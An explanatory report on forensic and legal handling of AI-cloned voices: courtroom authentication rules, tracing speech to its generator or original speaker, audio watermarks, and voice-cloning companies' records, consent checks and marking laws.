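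Two declarations can be enough because Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticity. The party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness with knowledge usually suffices. That testimony is much stronger if the witness watched the person speak than if the witness heard them over the phone.

The rule also lets a witness who knows a voice identify it on a recording. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defence argued that a recording of threats could be a deepfake, and prosecutors wanted to rely on a witness familiar with the defendant's voice. Mitchell cites the case in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* as a sign that the current rules are out of date. The listening experiments support that criticism, because Tang and Groh's listeners matched a clone to its target almost as often as they matched two real recordings of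 one speaker.

The federal committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough because, as Furman explains, such a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real.

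A detector's verdict might satisfy the first step, but not on its own. A "fake" verdict with a likelihood ratio of 15.5 makes fabrication more likely than not only if the probability beforehand was at least about 6%. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and the other party's known use of AI tools. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports eight entries on the list, none of which is a detector's score.

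A "real" result could help at the second step, but it is least reliable against a careful forger, who can test several versions of a fake on a detector and submit one that passes.

The September 2026 draft makes an exception for evidence that a party presents as a deepfake in the first place. This exception covers the usual fraud prosecution, in which the prosecutor wants the jury to hear the cloned voice. The prosecutor must still show that the file is the message the victim received and, if the charge depends on it, that the voice is synthetic.

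The committee has not adopted Rule 901(c) either, largely because few such disputes have reached it. In a January 2026 survey, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed replied, and the count excludes fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which someone was indicted in federal court on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant, though nobody has established that AI made it. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

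False claims can also mislead jurors even if the judge never rules on authenticity. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a dishonest person gains when people stop trusting recordings in general. Judges can already limit it, and Furman cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

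An unfounded deepfake claim can also damage the party who makes it. Mitchell reports that in *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defence wanted to disqualify the plaintiff's lawyers over statements caught on video. The plaintiff offered an expert report alleging that the videos were deepfakes. The court sided with the defence and treated the allegation as a further sign that the lawyers were protecting their own interests.

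### England and Wales, and Canada

In England and Wales, judges apply the common law to decide whether to admit expert evidence in criminal trials. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules could not determine admissibility. The accompanying practice directions suggest factors for judges to weigh, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method and whether the expert has properly accounted for the method's margin of uncertainty. An examiner who reports "97% fake" without an error rate for similar recordings would be open to challenge on all three. The committee also favoured requiring experts to state in their reports whether any regulator oversees their work.

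English criminal courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The presumption became notorious through the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted people using evidence from faulty accounting software. It should not be enough to establish that a detector's verdict is right, because a detector that is working correctly still flags some real recordings as synthetic. But a defendant may have trouble finding evidence of a fault without access to the vendor's system. Baroness Kidron raised this problem about computer evidence generally in the House of Lords in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that keeping the presumption in an age of deepfakes "creates distrust in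 the law". The presumption was still in force at the time.

Canadian law sets a low threshold for authenticating an electronic document, much like Rule 901. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published checklists to help judges handle evidence that a party admits, or someone suspects, is AI-made, according to Mach (2026) in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The checklists do not change the rules of evidence. Ontario may go further in civil cases. In early November, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's draft rules would cover deepfakes and that the text was due that month. *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*, a Canadian commentary from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, advises courts not to rely on detection software alone, because detectors often fall behind new generators.

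## Tracing a synthetic voice to a program or to a speaker

An examiner who has good grounds for calling a voice synthetic can then use source tracing to try to identify, from the sound alone, which generator made it. With a correct identification, police could learn which company to ask for customer records, connect a recording to software on a suspect's laptop, or find signs that two frauds used the same program.

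### Why generators leave traces

Developers train a generator until its speech sounds right to people, so they have little reason to remove quirks that nobody can hear. The last stage, usually a vocoder or a codec's decoder, produces every sound wave using the same learned calculations. Unlike a watermark, any traces it leaves are accidental. It may put slightly too much energy into some frequency bands and too little into others, whatever the words.

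Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, gave ten generators the same texts and voices and trained classifiers to identify which generator made each clip. The best classifier correctly identified the generator for 99.7% of the test clips and 85.7% of clips based on a different collection of speakers. The researchers then regenerated ten correctly traced sentences ten times each, with different random settings. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for Qwen3-TTS and 6 for XTTS-v2, and hardly at all for the others. Random variation therefore seems to leave most of a generator's trace intact.

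Many of the traces lie at high frequencies. The classifier in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) compares parts of a recording's spectrogram with stored pieces of its training recordings, so an examiner can see which piece it matched. For 38 of 44 generator families, the most important piece was centred above 3,000 hertz. The classifier locates these pieces only roughly, but the result suggests that attribution may be harder for calls that pass through older, narrow-band telephone networks, which remove most high frequencies.

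The traces are also fragile. Li and colleagues made small changes to the recordings, most of which a panel of 20 listeners could not hear. One such change cut the best classifier's accuracy by 48 points, and the effect varied widely between generators. The researchers still consider inaudible traces more reliable than audible ones, because asking a generator for happy, sad or angry speech usually had little effect on accuracy, though on the second collection angry speech cut it by 18 points for one generator. If a trace can disappear inaudibly, an examiner can't tell by listening whether a recording is still fit for tracing.

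### Choosing from a list

Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, report the highest accuracy so far, using a method called proxy-anchor learning. It works as follows:

1. A large pretrained network turns the recording into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A small trained layer transforms the list so that recordings from one generator end up close together and recordings from different generators end up far apart.
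3. Training also gives each generator a reference point, called a proxy.
4. The program compares a new recording with every proxy and names the generator whose proxy is nearest.
5. If even the nearest proxy is too far away, the program reports an unknown generator.

In a closed-set test, the true generator is always on the list of candidates, so the program only has to choose one. An open-set test includes generators that the program has never seen, as police casework will. Source verification compares two recordings to test whether the same generator made both. It needs no list, and nobody has to be able to name the generator.

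Neamtu and colleagues used MLAAD, a public collection of synthetic speech from 140 text-to-speech systems in 51 languages. They held out 20 systems for the open-set test. Accuracy on the other 120 was 98.23%, rising to 99.76% when they merged closely related versions into 110 classes. A much simpler statistical method, given the same lists of numbers, reached 99.59%, so the closed-set task was easy for any reasonable method. Each system's test clips were a random sample from the same batch of recordings as its training clips, which probably raised accuracy.

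Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, studied what happens when the examiner's reference recordings don't quite match the criminal's program. They saved four text-to-speech designs at nine stages of training each, which made 40 versions including the official releases. Their method finds the 56 recordings on file most similar to the one being examined and names the generator that appears most often among them. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the method finds most of a generator's recordings and seldom attributes other recordings to it.

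All three studies found it harder to identify the exact version of a program than its general design:

| Study | Exact version | Family or design |
|---|---|---|
| Neamtu and colleagues | 98.2% correct, 120 systems | 99.8% correct, 110 classes |
| Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro | 88.1% correct, 54 versions | 99.7% correct, 44 families |
| Pîrlogeanu and colleagues | F1 of 0.45 to 0.52, 40 versions | F1 of 0.98, 4 designs |

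An examiner can therefore support "this came from some version of XTTS" much better than "this came from the version on the suspect's laptop".

### When the reference recordings don't match

Some cloning methods adjust the generator to each new voice. To imitate this, Pîrlogeanu and colleagues further trained each official release on 500 recordings of a different reader. They also replaced a generator's vocoder with one from another generator. The table gives the F1 for identifying the right design out of four, using features from two pretrained networks; guessing would score about 0.25.

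| Disputed recordings | References on file | wav2vec2 | w2v-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| From versions on file | The same 40 versions | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| From earlier training stages | Official releases only | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Made with another generator's vocoder | Versions with their usual vocoders | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Adapted to a new voice | Official releases only | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Original or adapted to a new voice | Official releases and adapted versions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

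When the references included only the original generator, one network did little better than guessing on an adapted version. Adding the nine earlier training stages to the references did not help. Grad-TTS was mistaken for a different design, Matcha-TTS, in 65% of cases. The problem may be smaller for zero-shot cloning, which leaves the generator unchanged, but the study did not test this.

The F1 of 0.99 in the last row suggests the comparison could work well when police seize a computer with an adapted model on it, because they can use that model to make their own reference recordings. But the alternatives in this test were quite different programs. A defence expert would ask how often the method confuses the suspect's model with someone else's adaptation of the same original, and the study does not report this.

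Tracing programs can also learn to recognise the voice instead of the generator. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro trained their classifier on English recordings and tested it on 38 other languages. Average accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 99.7% on English recordings from the same generators. Much of the drop came from four generator families whose training clips had all imitated one audiobook reader. Without those four families, accuracy in the remaining 34 languages was 89.1%. An examiner could reduce this problem by using every generator under consideration to make reference recordings in the voice the fraudster imitated.

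Compression can lower accuracy as much as a missing reference. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, set the rules of the analysis in advance, trained classifiers on clean audio and then compressed the test clips. Average F1 on clean clips ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. It fell by 0.50 to 0.76 in the worst conditions, which were mostly MP3 at 8 kilobits per second or Opus at 6, both very low data rates. F1 for a smaller version of the proxy-anchor method fell by up to 0.63. Other settings did not measurably reduce performance, so an examiner needs to know how the particular file was compressed. These classifiers chose among only three to five sources, and compression would probably reduce accuracy more with 110.

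### Generators that are not on the list

A program that can only choose from a list of known generators will attribute every recording to one of them, even if the recording came from a generator too new to be on the list. Two open-set tests gave different results for how well programs avoid this mistake. Neamtu and colleagues set their threshold to catch 95% of recordings from unknown generators, so about one in twenty would still be attributed to a known generator. At about that setting, the program wrongly labelled 2% of recordings from known generators as unknown.

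The classifier built by Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro did much worse, correctly rejecting only 69% of recordings from 11 unfamiliar families. It rejected 94% of those from MiniCPM-o-2.6 but only 2% of those from Veena, and it attributed 99.7% of the Veena recordings to a single known program, a version of Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus are built on the same language model, which probably explains the confusion. An expert who relied on this classifier in court could have attributed nearly every Veena recording to the same wrong program.

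The test conditions may account for much of the difference between the two studies. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro tested systems that were new to the collection, much as police would encounter them, and set the threshold using known generators. Neamtu and colleagues set their threshold partly using other unknown systems, and they leave recordings from outside the laboratory to future work.

An examiner who suspects a new generator can often make a few reference recordings with it. Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes*, measured how much this helps. They define a source as a design together with its training data and settings, because the same design trained on other data leaves a different trace. Their methods had an F1 of about 0.95 on known sources. They then tested 64 sources, including 43 that the methods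 had not been trained on. The F1 was 0.68 to 0.72 with one reference recording per source and 0.80 to 0.85 with five. Making more recordings takes little effort, so an examiner has good reason to make several.

### Do two recordings share a generator?

Police may want to link two frauds before they know which program was involved. Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes*, proposed comparing a recording with a small set of references from one generator, much as a speaker-recognition system compares voices. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) reduces the task to comparing two recordings, which suits a detective with one voicemail from each victim.

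Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, tested how reliably comparing two recordings shows whether they came from the same generator. Their better method trains a network to identify which of 24 known generators produced a recording, then measures how similar the network's internal representations of two recordings are. With one reference recording, this method had an equal error rate of 8.6% on MLAAD, which also supplied its training data. Networks trained directly on pairs had rates of 12% to 15%. On STOPA, which none of the networks were trained on, every method had a rate of about 28% to 32%.

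Firc and colleagues trained classifiers solely to separate two named programs, but the classifiers could not tell some related programs apart. The equal error rate was 49% for the large and small versions of Parler and 50% for two versions of VITS, about the same as guessing, but only 2% for two versions of Bark trained on different data. The network seems to respond more to a generator's training data than to its size. Two criminals, one using the large Parler and the other the small one, may therefore appear to use the same program.

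Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, report better results from a system that combines a speech-recognition network with a language model. For generators absent from the training data, the equal error rate was 6.2% if the design was familiar and 15.0% if it was also new. They made the test harder by including pairs of different generators with the same kind of design and vocoder. But their training data included parts of both MLAAD and STOPA, so the recording conditions in the test may have matched their training data more closely than STOPA matched Firc's.

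Dividing the share of true matches found by the share of wrong matches accepted gives the likelihood ratio for a reported match:

| Test | Threshold | True matches found | Wrong matches accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firc and colleagues, familiar data | Equal errors | 91.4% | 8.6% | 11 |
| Firc and colleagues, familiar data | Strict | 19.3% | 0.1% | 190 |
| Firc and colleagues, unfamiliar data | Equal errors | 69.2% | 30.8% | 2.2 |
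| Firc and colleagues, unfamiliar data | Strict | 1.2% | 0.1% | 12 |
| Xiao and Dang, new generators of known design | Equal errors | 93.8% | 6.2% | 15 |
| Xiao and Dang, new designs | Equal errors | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.7 |

The unfamiliar-data rows are the closest to police work. Suppose criminals used 20 generators equally often, so that two unrelated voicemails had a 5% chance of coming from the same one. A match at the equal-error threshold would raise that chance to about 11%. A match at the strict threshold would raise it to about 38%, so the voicemails would still be more likely to have come from different generators. The ratio of 12 for the strict threshold is uncertain, because the share of true matches found varied widely between training runs.

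The strict threshold also makes matches very rare. Suppose a police force compares a new voicemail with 1,010 old recordings, ten of which came from the same generator. At the equal-error threshold, it would find about seven of the ten, along with 308 wrong matches. At the strict threshold, it would get about one wrong match and most likely none of the ten. The lack of a match at the strict threshold is therefore almost no evidence that two recordings came from different generators.

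### A shared program is not a shared offender

Even proof that the same program generated two recordings would be limited evidence that one person committed both frauds. Suppose each offender always uses one program, and 5% of fraudulent recordings come from the program in question. A second offender would then have a 5% chance of matching the first by coincidence, so the match would be 20 times more probable if one offender made both recordings. With the error rates that Firc and colleagues measured on unfamiliar data, the ratio would be about 8 at the strict threshold and 2 at the other. If half of all fraudsters used the program, even a perfect test could give a ratio of only 2.

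The same problem arises when police compare a recording with the software on a suspect's computer. If the recording came from XTTS and the suspect has XTTS, he is one of many people who do, including hobbyists, students and researchers. A match is stronger evidence if the program is rare or if the suspect has adapted it to the voice of the victim's relative. A mismatch can help clear him if tests on similar recordings show that the method would probably have recognised his program's output.

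Tracing is most useful when it points to a commercial service, as it did after voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned voice of President Biden in January 2024. But a wrong result wastes time and could expose an innocent customer's records to police. Investigators do better to use the result to choose which company to ask first, and then confirm it with the company's own records.

### Can the voice identify the offender?

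Comparing a cloned voice with the person it imitates can't identify the offender or distinguish one suspect from another. How closely a voicemail in a daughter's voice resembles genuine recordings of her may only reflect how well the program copied her voice.

Text-to-speech contains no trace of the offender's own voice. Voice conversion can preserve some, but ordinary speaker-recognition software still largely fails to identify the speaker from converted speech. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used system on speech from seven conversion methods, with 40 candidate speakers. The system ranked the true speaker first in about 7% of cases, compared with 84% for unconverted speech and the 2.5% expected from guessing.

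Researchers train systems on converted speech, labelling each recording with the person who originally spoke. An early experiment, *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022), tested whether such a system could detect when two converted recordings had the same original speaker. The equal error rate ranged from 6.6% to 25.0% across four conversion methods used in training, and was highest for SigVC, which is designed to remove information about the original speaker. Results on methods absent from training were "far from satisfactory".

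A 2024 competition extended this to 16 conversion methods. *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline system trained on eight of them. Its equal error rates were 7% to 33% on those eight and 10% to 45% on the rest. A system trained on only one method performed close to chance on many of the others, so variety in the training data matters a great deal. The winning entry, described in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024), reduced the average error rate over all 16 methods from 20.6% to 16.8%.

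These tests compare two converted recordings, so they could help police link calls in which one person used several false voices. To identify a suspect, police need to compare a converted recording with the suspect's natural voice. Zhang and colleagues built a system called TRIDENT to make that comparison.

### How TRIDENT performs

TRIDENT reduces a recording to a voiceprint, a list of 192 numbers meant to describe the person who originally spoke. It does not restore that person's voice as audio. During training, one part of the system learns to recognise the conversion method and another the imitated person. This helps the main part separate both influences from what remains of the original speaker. The program then compares the voiceprint with those of known candidates, whose voiceprints are each made from three natural recordings.

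| Test | Candidates | Equal error rate | True speaker ranked first | True speaker in first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conversion methods | 40 | 4.2% | 91% | 99% |
| Familiar methods, more candidates | 231 | 4.6% | 70% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar conversion methods | 40 | 9.1% | 72% | 93% |
| Familiar methods, mobile phone call | 40 | 10.0% | 79% | 96% |

For the phone test, Zhang and colleagues played converted speech through a studio loudspeaker into an iPhone, which sent it over a commercial mobile network to another iPhone. The study's main figures for real-world use, an error rate of 7.14% and the right speaker ranked first in 86% of cases, are averages that also include better results from calls over Discord, an internet chat service. In the phone test alone, the right speaker ranked first in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the conversion method.

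None of these tests combined a phone call with an unfamiliar conversion method, although a real case could easily involve both. Researchers published the seven familiar methods between 2020 and 2024, and newer converters may preserve less of the speaker. TRIDENT did badly on one-second clips and began to work at about five seconds. It ranked the right speaker first in 80% of cases when it had one natural recording per candidate, and in 96% when it had twenty. Its accuracy dropped noticeably on Chinese because all the training speech was English.

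A ranking is only useful if the offender is on the list, because the program will rank someone first even if the offender is not. Zhang and colleagues recommend a minimum similarity score, below which the program reports no match. At the equal-error threshold for phone calls, a match is about 9 times as probable for the true speaker as for someone else, which is weak support on the ENFSI scale. A search of 1,000 other people's voices at that threshold would produce about 100 false matches.

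The candidates in the main test were readers of English audiobooks, men and women with a range of voices. Real suspects may be brothers, or young men from one town with the same accent, and the program would probably confuse them more often. An examiner also has to establish that the recording was made by voice conversion, because the program would still rank the candidates if it were given text-to-speech, and that ranking would be meaningless.

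The method is therefore better suited to ranking a short list of suspects than to accusing anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing up the list from other evidence, such as phone numbers or financial transactions, and using the voiceprint to decide whom to investigate first. If nobody matches, police can keep the voiceprint and compare it with the voices of later suspects.

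## Watermarks and the records of voice-cloning companies

Source tracing relies on traces that a generator leaves by accident. A voice-cloning company can make its output easier to recognise by adding a watermark, an inaudible signal that its own software can find later. If the company also keeps good records, it may be able to tell police which customer made the recording.

### How a watermark works

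*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes how AudioSeal, an open-source watermark from Meta, uses two neural networks. The first adds a faint pattern to the finished sound wave, mostly where people are unlikely to notice it. The second checks every point in a suspect recording for that pattern, so it can show which part carries the watermark. That would help if someone had pasted a synthetic sentence into a real call.

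The pattern can also carry a 32-bit message, repeated throughout the clip. This allows about 4.3 billion different messages, enough for an identification number but not for a customer's name or the text the customer typed. The company therefore needs a database that links the number to an account.

ElevenLabs uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. In the company announcement *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says that each file gets its own pattern and that the pattern survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. Fletcher describes the detection rate as high and the false positive rate as low, but gives no figures.

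### What a positive or negative result proves

Serra and colleagues report that AudioSeal's accuracy is close to 100% on undistorted audio, with almost no false detections. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the recording contains watermarked sound. It is weaker evidence that the voice is synthetic, because AudioSeal's software is public and anyone can use it to add a watermark to a genuine recording. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the embedding software private and releasing only the detector. Fletcher writes that SynthID met ElevenLabs' requirement that nobody can copy the watermark onto audio the company did not generate, but gives no details of the company's tests.

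The watermark may also come from something other than the voice. ElevenLabs planned to watermark its music and sound effects too, so a human mimic who played generated hospital noise in the background could produce a positive result.

ElevenLabs' public tool, *Audio detector*, first looks for a watermark. If it finds none, it uses a classifier, a program that looks for accidental traces of ElevenLabs' generators. Either method can produce a positive result, but the classifier is less reliable, so police who use the tool need to know which method produced the result. ElevenLabs claims that, on unmodified files, 99% of the classifier's positive results are right (precision) and that it finds 80% of the company's own clips (recall).

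Precision depends on the mix of recordings in the test, which ElevenLabs does not specify. If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 99. If nine-tenths did, it would be only 11. When ElevenLabs introduced the classifier, it claimed over 90% accuracy on clips that had been through a codec or had echo added, and lower accuracy after further processing.

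Failing to find a watermark proves very little. The voice may be real, another program may have produced it, or the watermark may not have survived the call. The recording may also predate the watermark, which ElevenLabs audio from before June 2026 doesn't have, according to the company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. The first phase covered text-to-speech by free users and some paid features, and the company planned to extend it to all subscriptions and audio products during July. Cloning required a credit card in January 2024, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). If that was still true in June 2026, the first phase may have missed many clones. Speech that customers generate through ElevenLabs with other companies' models generally has no watermark either.

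If 30% of the clones in fraud calls carried an ElevenLabs watermark, and half of those watermarks survived the call, the detector would find only 15% of the clones. A negative result would then be about 1.2 times as likely for a real voice as for a clone, which is almost no evidence that the voice is real.

### Compression, calls and loudspeakers

Distortion usually damages a watermark's message before it makes the watermark undetectable. Serra and colleagues cite a test of Audiowmark, a watermark based on traditional signal processing, in which common modifications raised the share of wrongly read bits from about 3% to 14%. The share for WavMark, which uses a neural network, was about 0.5% in similar conditions. If bit errors are independent, a 32-bit message has an 85% chance of surviving intact at an error rate of 0.5%, and less than a 1% chance at 14%.

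Neural codecs do more damage. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) introduces a watermark called DeltaMark and compares it with older ones after compression by the codec EnCodec:

| Watermark and treatment | Watermark detected | Whole message recovered |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal, four passes at 24 kilobits per second | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| DeltaMark, four passes at 24 kilobits per second | 89.3% | 24.6% |
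| DeltaMark, 6 kilobits per second | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| DeltaMark, 3 kilobits per second | 54.6% | 4.1% |

WavMark produced no detections after the four passes. Four passes is a severe test, and DeltaMark had the advantage of training with codecs, but detectors could often find its watermark without fully reading it. Police might then learn which company to approach, but the watermark would not identify the file or account.

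A misread message can also implicate the wrong customer. If a company had already issued a billion of the 4.3 billion possible messages, a randomly corrupted one would match a customer's record nearly a quarter of the time. An error-correcting code reduces this risk by adding extra bits that let software repair or reject a damaged message. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, include such a code in their watermark. They developed the watermark because existing ones added after generation fail under neural codecs and noise-removal software, which can both be part of ordinary transmission. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained a watermark with two low-rate codecs, Mimi and SNAC, and reports promising robustness to codecs not used in training.

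There seem to be no published figures for how often an AudioSeal or SynthID watermark survives an ordinary telephone call. An examiner could measure this by sending clips from the voice-cloning company's service through the phone and application used in the case.

A 2025 study cited by Serra and colleagues, who give no detection rates, found every available audio watermark vulnerable to playback through a loudspeaker and re-recording. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone may therefore destroy the watermark without knowing it was there. Researchers have also shown that people can remove current watermarks deliberately.

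### What the company may hold

The company's records can help even when the watermark is gone. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 24 November, lists the kinds of information it collects:

| Record | What it could tell police | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, phone number and address | Who the customer claimed to be | The customer may have lied |
| Payment | Which card or account paid | An outside processor collects the details, so police may need a second legal order |
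| IP address (the network address) and device details | Which connection and device the customer used | Several people may share them |
| Uploaded voice sample and voice model | Whose voice the customer cloned | Anyone could have copied a public video |
| Entered text and generated audio | Whether the words match what the victim heard | Voice conversion involves no typed text |
| Times of use | Whether the customer was active shortly before the call | A fraudster can prepare a clip days earlier |

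A customer's account also has a History tab that lists past generations, according to ElevenLabs' *Legal and Safety*. The list could be useful if police seize a suspect's computer while it is still logged in and have legal authority to search the account.

ElevenLabs sets no fixed retention period for most of these records. It keeps them for as long as it needs them, for example while the customer has an account, or for as long as the law requires. It keeps the data it generates about a voice for at most three years after the customer's last interaction, unless the law requires or allows longer, but may delete it much sooner. Customers can also delete their accounts or ask the company to delete their information.

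The policy does not cover people who use ElevenLabs through another business, such as a video application built on its technology. That business's contract with ElevenLabs governs their data, and police may have to ask the business for the customer's name.

### From a recording to a named account

If the Kolkata caller had left a voicemail and source tracing had pointed to ElevenLabs, police could first ask the company to check the original file against its own output. A detective should get written approval before using the public detector, because ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies, including police, to have it before using the company's services.

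A voice-cloning company could check a recording for a watermark, but it might also be able to search its own records for a match. If it has kept the audio it generated, it could use audio fingerprinting, as song-recognition apps do. This technique compares a compact description of the recording with a database of known sounds, and it tolerates some noise and compression. If the company has kept the text, it could search for an unusual phrase from the message. This could work even without a recording, as long as the victim remembered the words accurately.

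Fletcher writes that ElevenLabs' systems can trace content back to the user who generated it, but does not explain how. Tracing can be quick. The New Hampshire attorney general's office gave Bloomberg a recording of the fake Biden call on 22 January 2024, and by 27 January ElevenLabs had banned the account, as Fortune reported. It was unclear at the time whether the company had given the account's payment details to the authorities.

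Police should send a preservation request early, asking the company to keep the relevant records while they obtain a legal order. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), which covers all its services, including synthetic speech, its American company preserves data for up to 90 days after a valid request, and police can extend this by another 90. Without a request, OpenAI may delete the records in the normal course of business.

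OpenAI requires American police to have at least a subpoena or its equivalent to obtain information such as account details, and a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content. Typed text, voice samples and generated audio would presumably count as content. The legal order must also specify a time period and identify the account unambiguously. Police who have only a recording can't identify the account until someone matches the recording to it.

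OpenAI normally tells customers before it discloses their data, and may also tell them when it receives a preservation request. Police who don't want to alert a suspect need a legal ban on notice, such as a nondisclosure order. In an emergency, OpenAI may release data without being ordered to, but only to prevent death or serious physical injury, so a threat of financial loss would not be enough.

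ElevenLabs' published policies are less specific. The company may give information to police when the law requires it, or to find, stop or report illegal activity. In *Safety*, it promises to refer crimes to law enforcement. Neither its privacy policy nor its prohibited use policy specifies a preservation period or which legal order each kind of record requires. Authorities in the European Union can contact its Polish subsidiary, which represents the company there under its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* arrangements.

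To find the person behind a named account, police can trace the payment details to a bank and the IP address to an internet provider, which may be able to identify who was using the connection at that time.

### Where the path breaks

A criminal who runs a downloaded generator, such as GPT-SoVITS, XTTS or F5-TTS, leaves no records with a voice-cloning company. Watermarking with AudioSeal can be a separate step after generation, so the criminal can also skip it. Police then have to identify a suspect by other means before they can search the computer that generated the voice.

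A commercial account may lead to the wrong person if the fraudster used a stolen card or took over a real customer's account. Some companies have not asked customers who they are. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, told a Senate subcommittee that many of the six cloning services it had examined did not take basic precautions, such as collecting identifying information.

Requesting records from another country adds further delay. ElevenLabs stores personal information in the United States, so the police in Kolkata might need American legal process. OpenAI's American company requires foreign requests that it cannot accept directly to go through a formal route between governments, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Its Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires an order under Irish law. These requests can take many months, and the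 180 days of preservation may run out first. A company in a country that does not cooperate may never answer.

### Tests of consent checks

A company can make fraud harder by checking that the person whose voice a customer uploads has agreed to the cloning. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the customer to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

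The other two did somewhat better. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got round this with recorded speech. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was harder to fake, though a clone from another service could produce it.

A consent check can also create evidence. A recorded statement may contain the offender's own voice, and even a ticked box records the customer's claim to have permission. If the victim's relative never gave permission, the false claim could help show intent.

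In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED how they confirm consent and how many users they have flagged (Axios, *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). ElevenLabs replied that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and uses software and people to look for violations. The other three did not immediately respond. In July the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, alleging that Speechify still relied on little more than a tick-box to confirm consent.

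ElevenLabs also requires technological verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool, and under its November privacy policy it may ask a customer to record a sample to confirm that an uploaded voice is theirs. Unlike a list of blocked celebrities, such a check could stop a stranger from cloning the voice of an ordinary person's daughter.

### Marking laws

The European Union, China and India now require some companies to mark synthetic speech, but these rules do little to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model.

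In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, confirms that this includes audio. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's article *You talkin' to me?*. The law firm Cobalt explains that people who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes.

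The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so the developer of a downloadable voice-cloning program may have to make it mark the audio it generates. But a user who controls the program may be able to disable the marking, and older copies without it will remain in circulation.

A mark that complies with the law may be useless after a phone call. Companies can put information in a file's metadata, sometimes with a cryptographic signature that shows who made the file, but a call transmits only the sound. Serra and colleagues conclude that no single technique meets all of Article 50's requirements and recommend combining several. Police also have to check each company's watermark separately. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *EU AI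 Act December 2 2026 legacy systems watermarking grace period expiry*.

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required online services to put hidden labels in the metadata of synthetic files and, for content such as imitated voices, to add a label that people can notice. A service may omit the noticeable label if the customer asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep information about that customer for at least six months. The measures forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously, but they can't ensure that an offline program creates a customer record.

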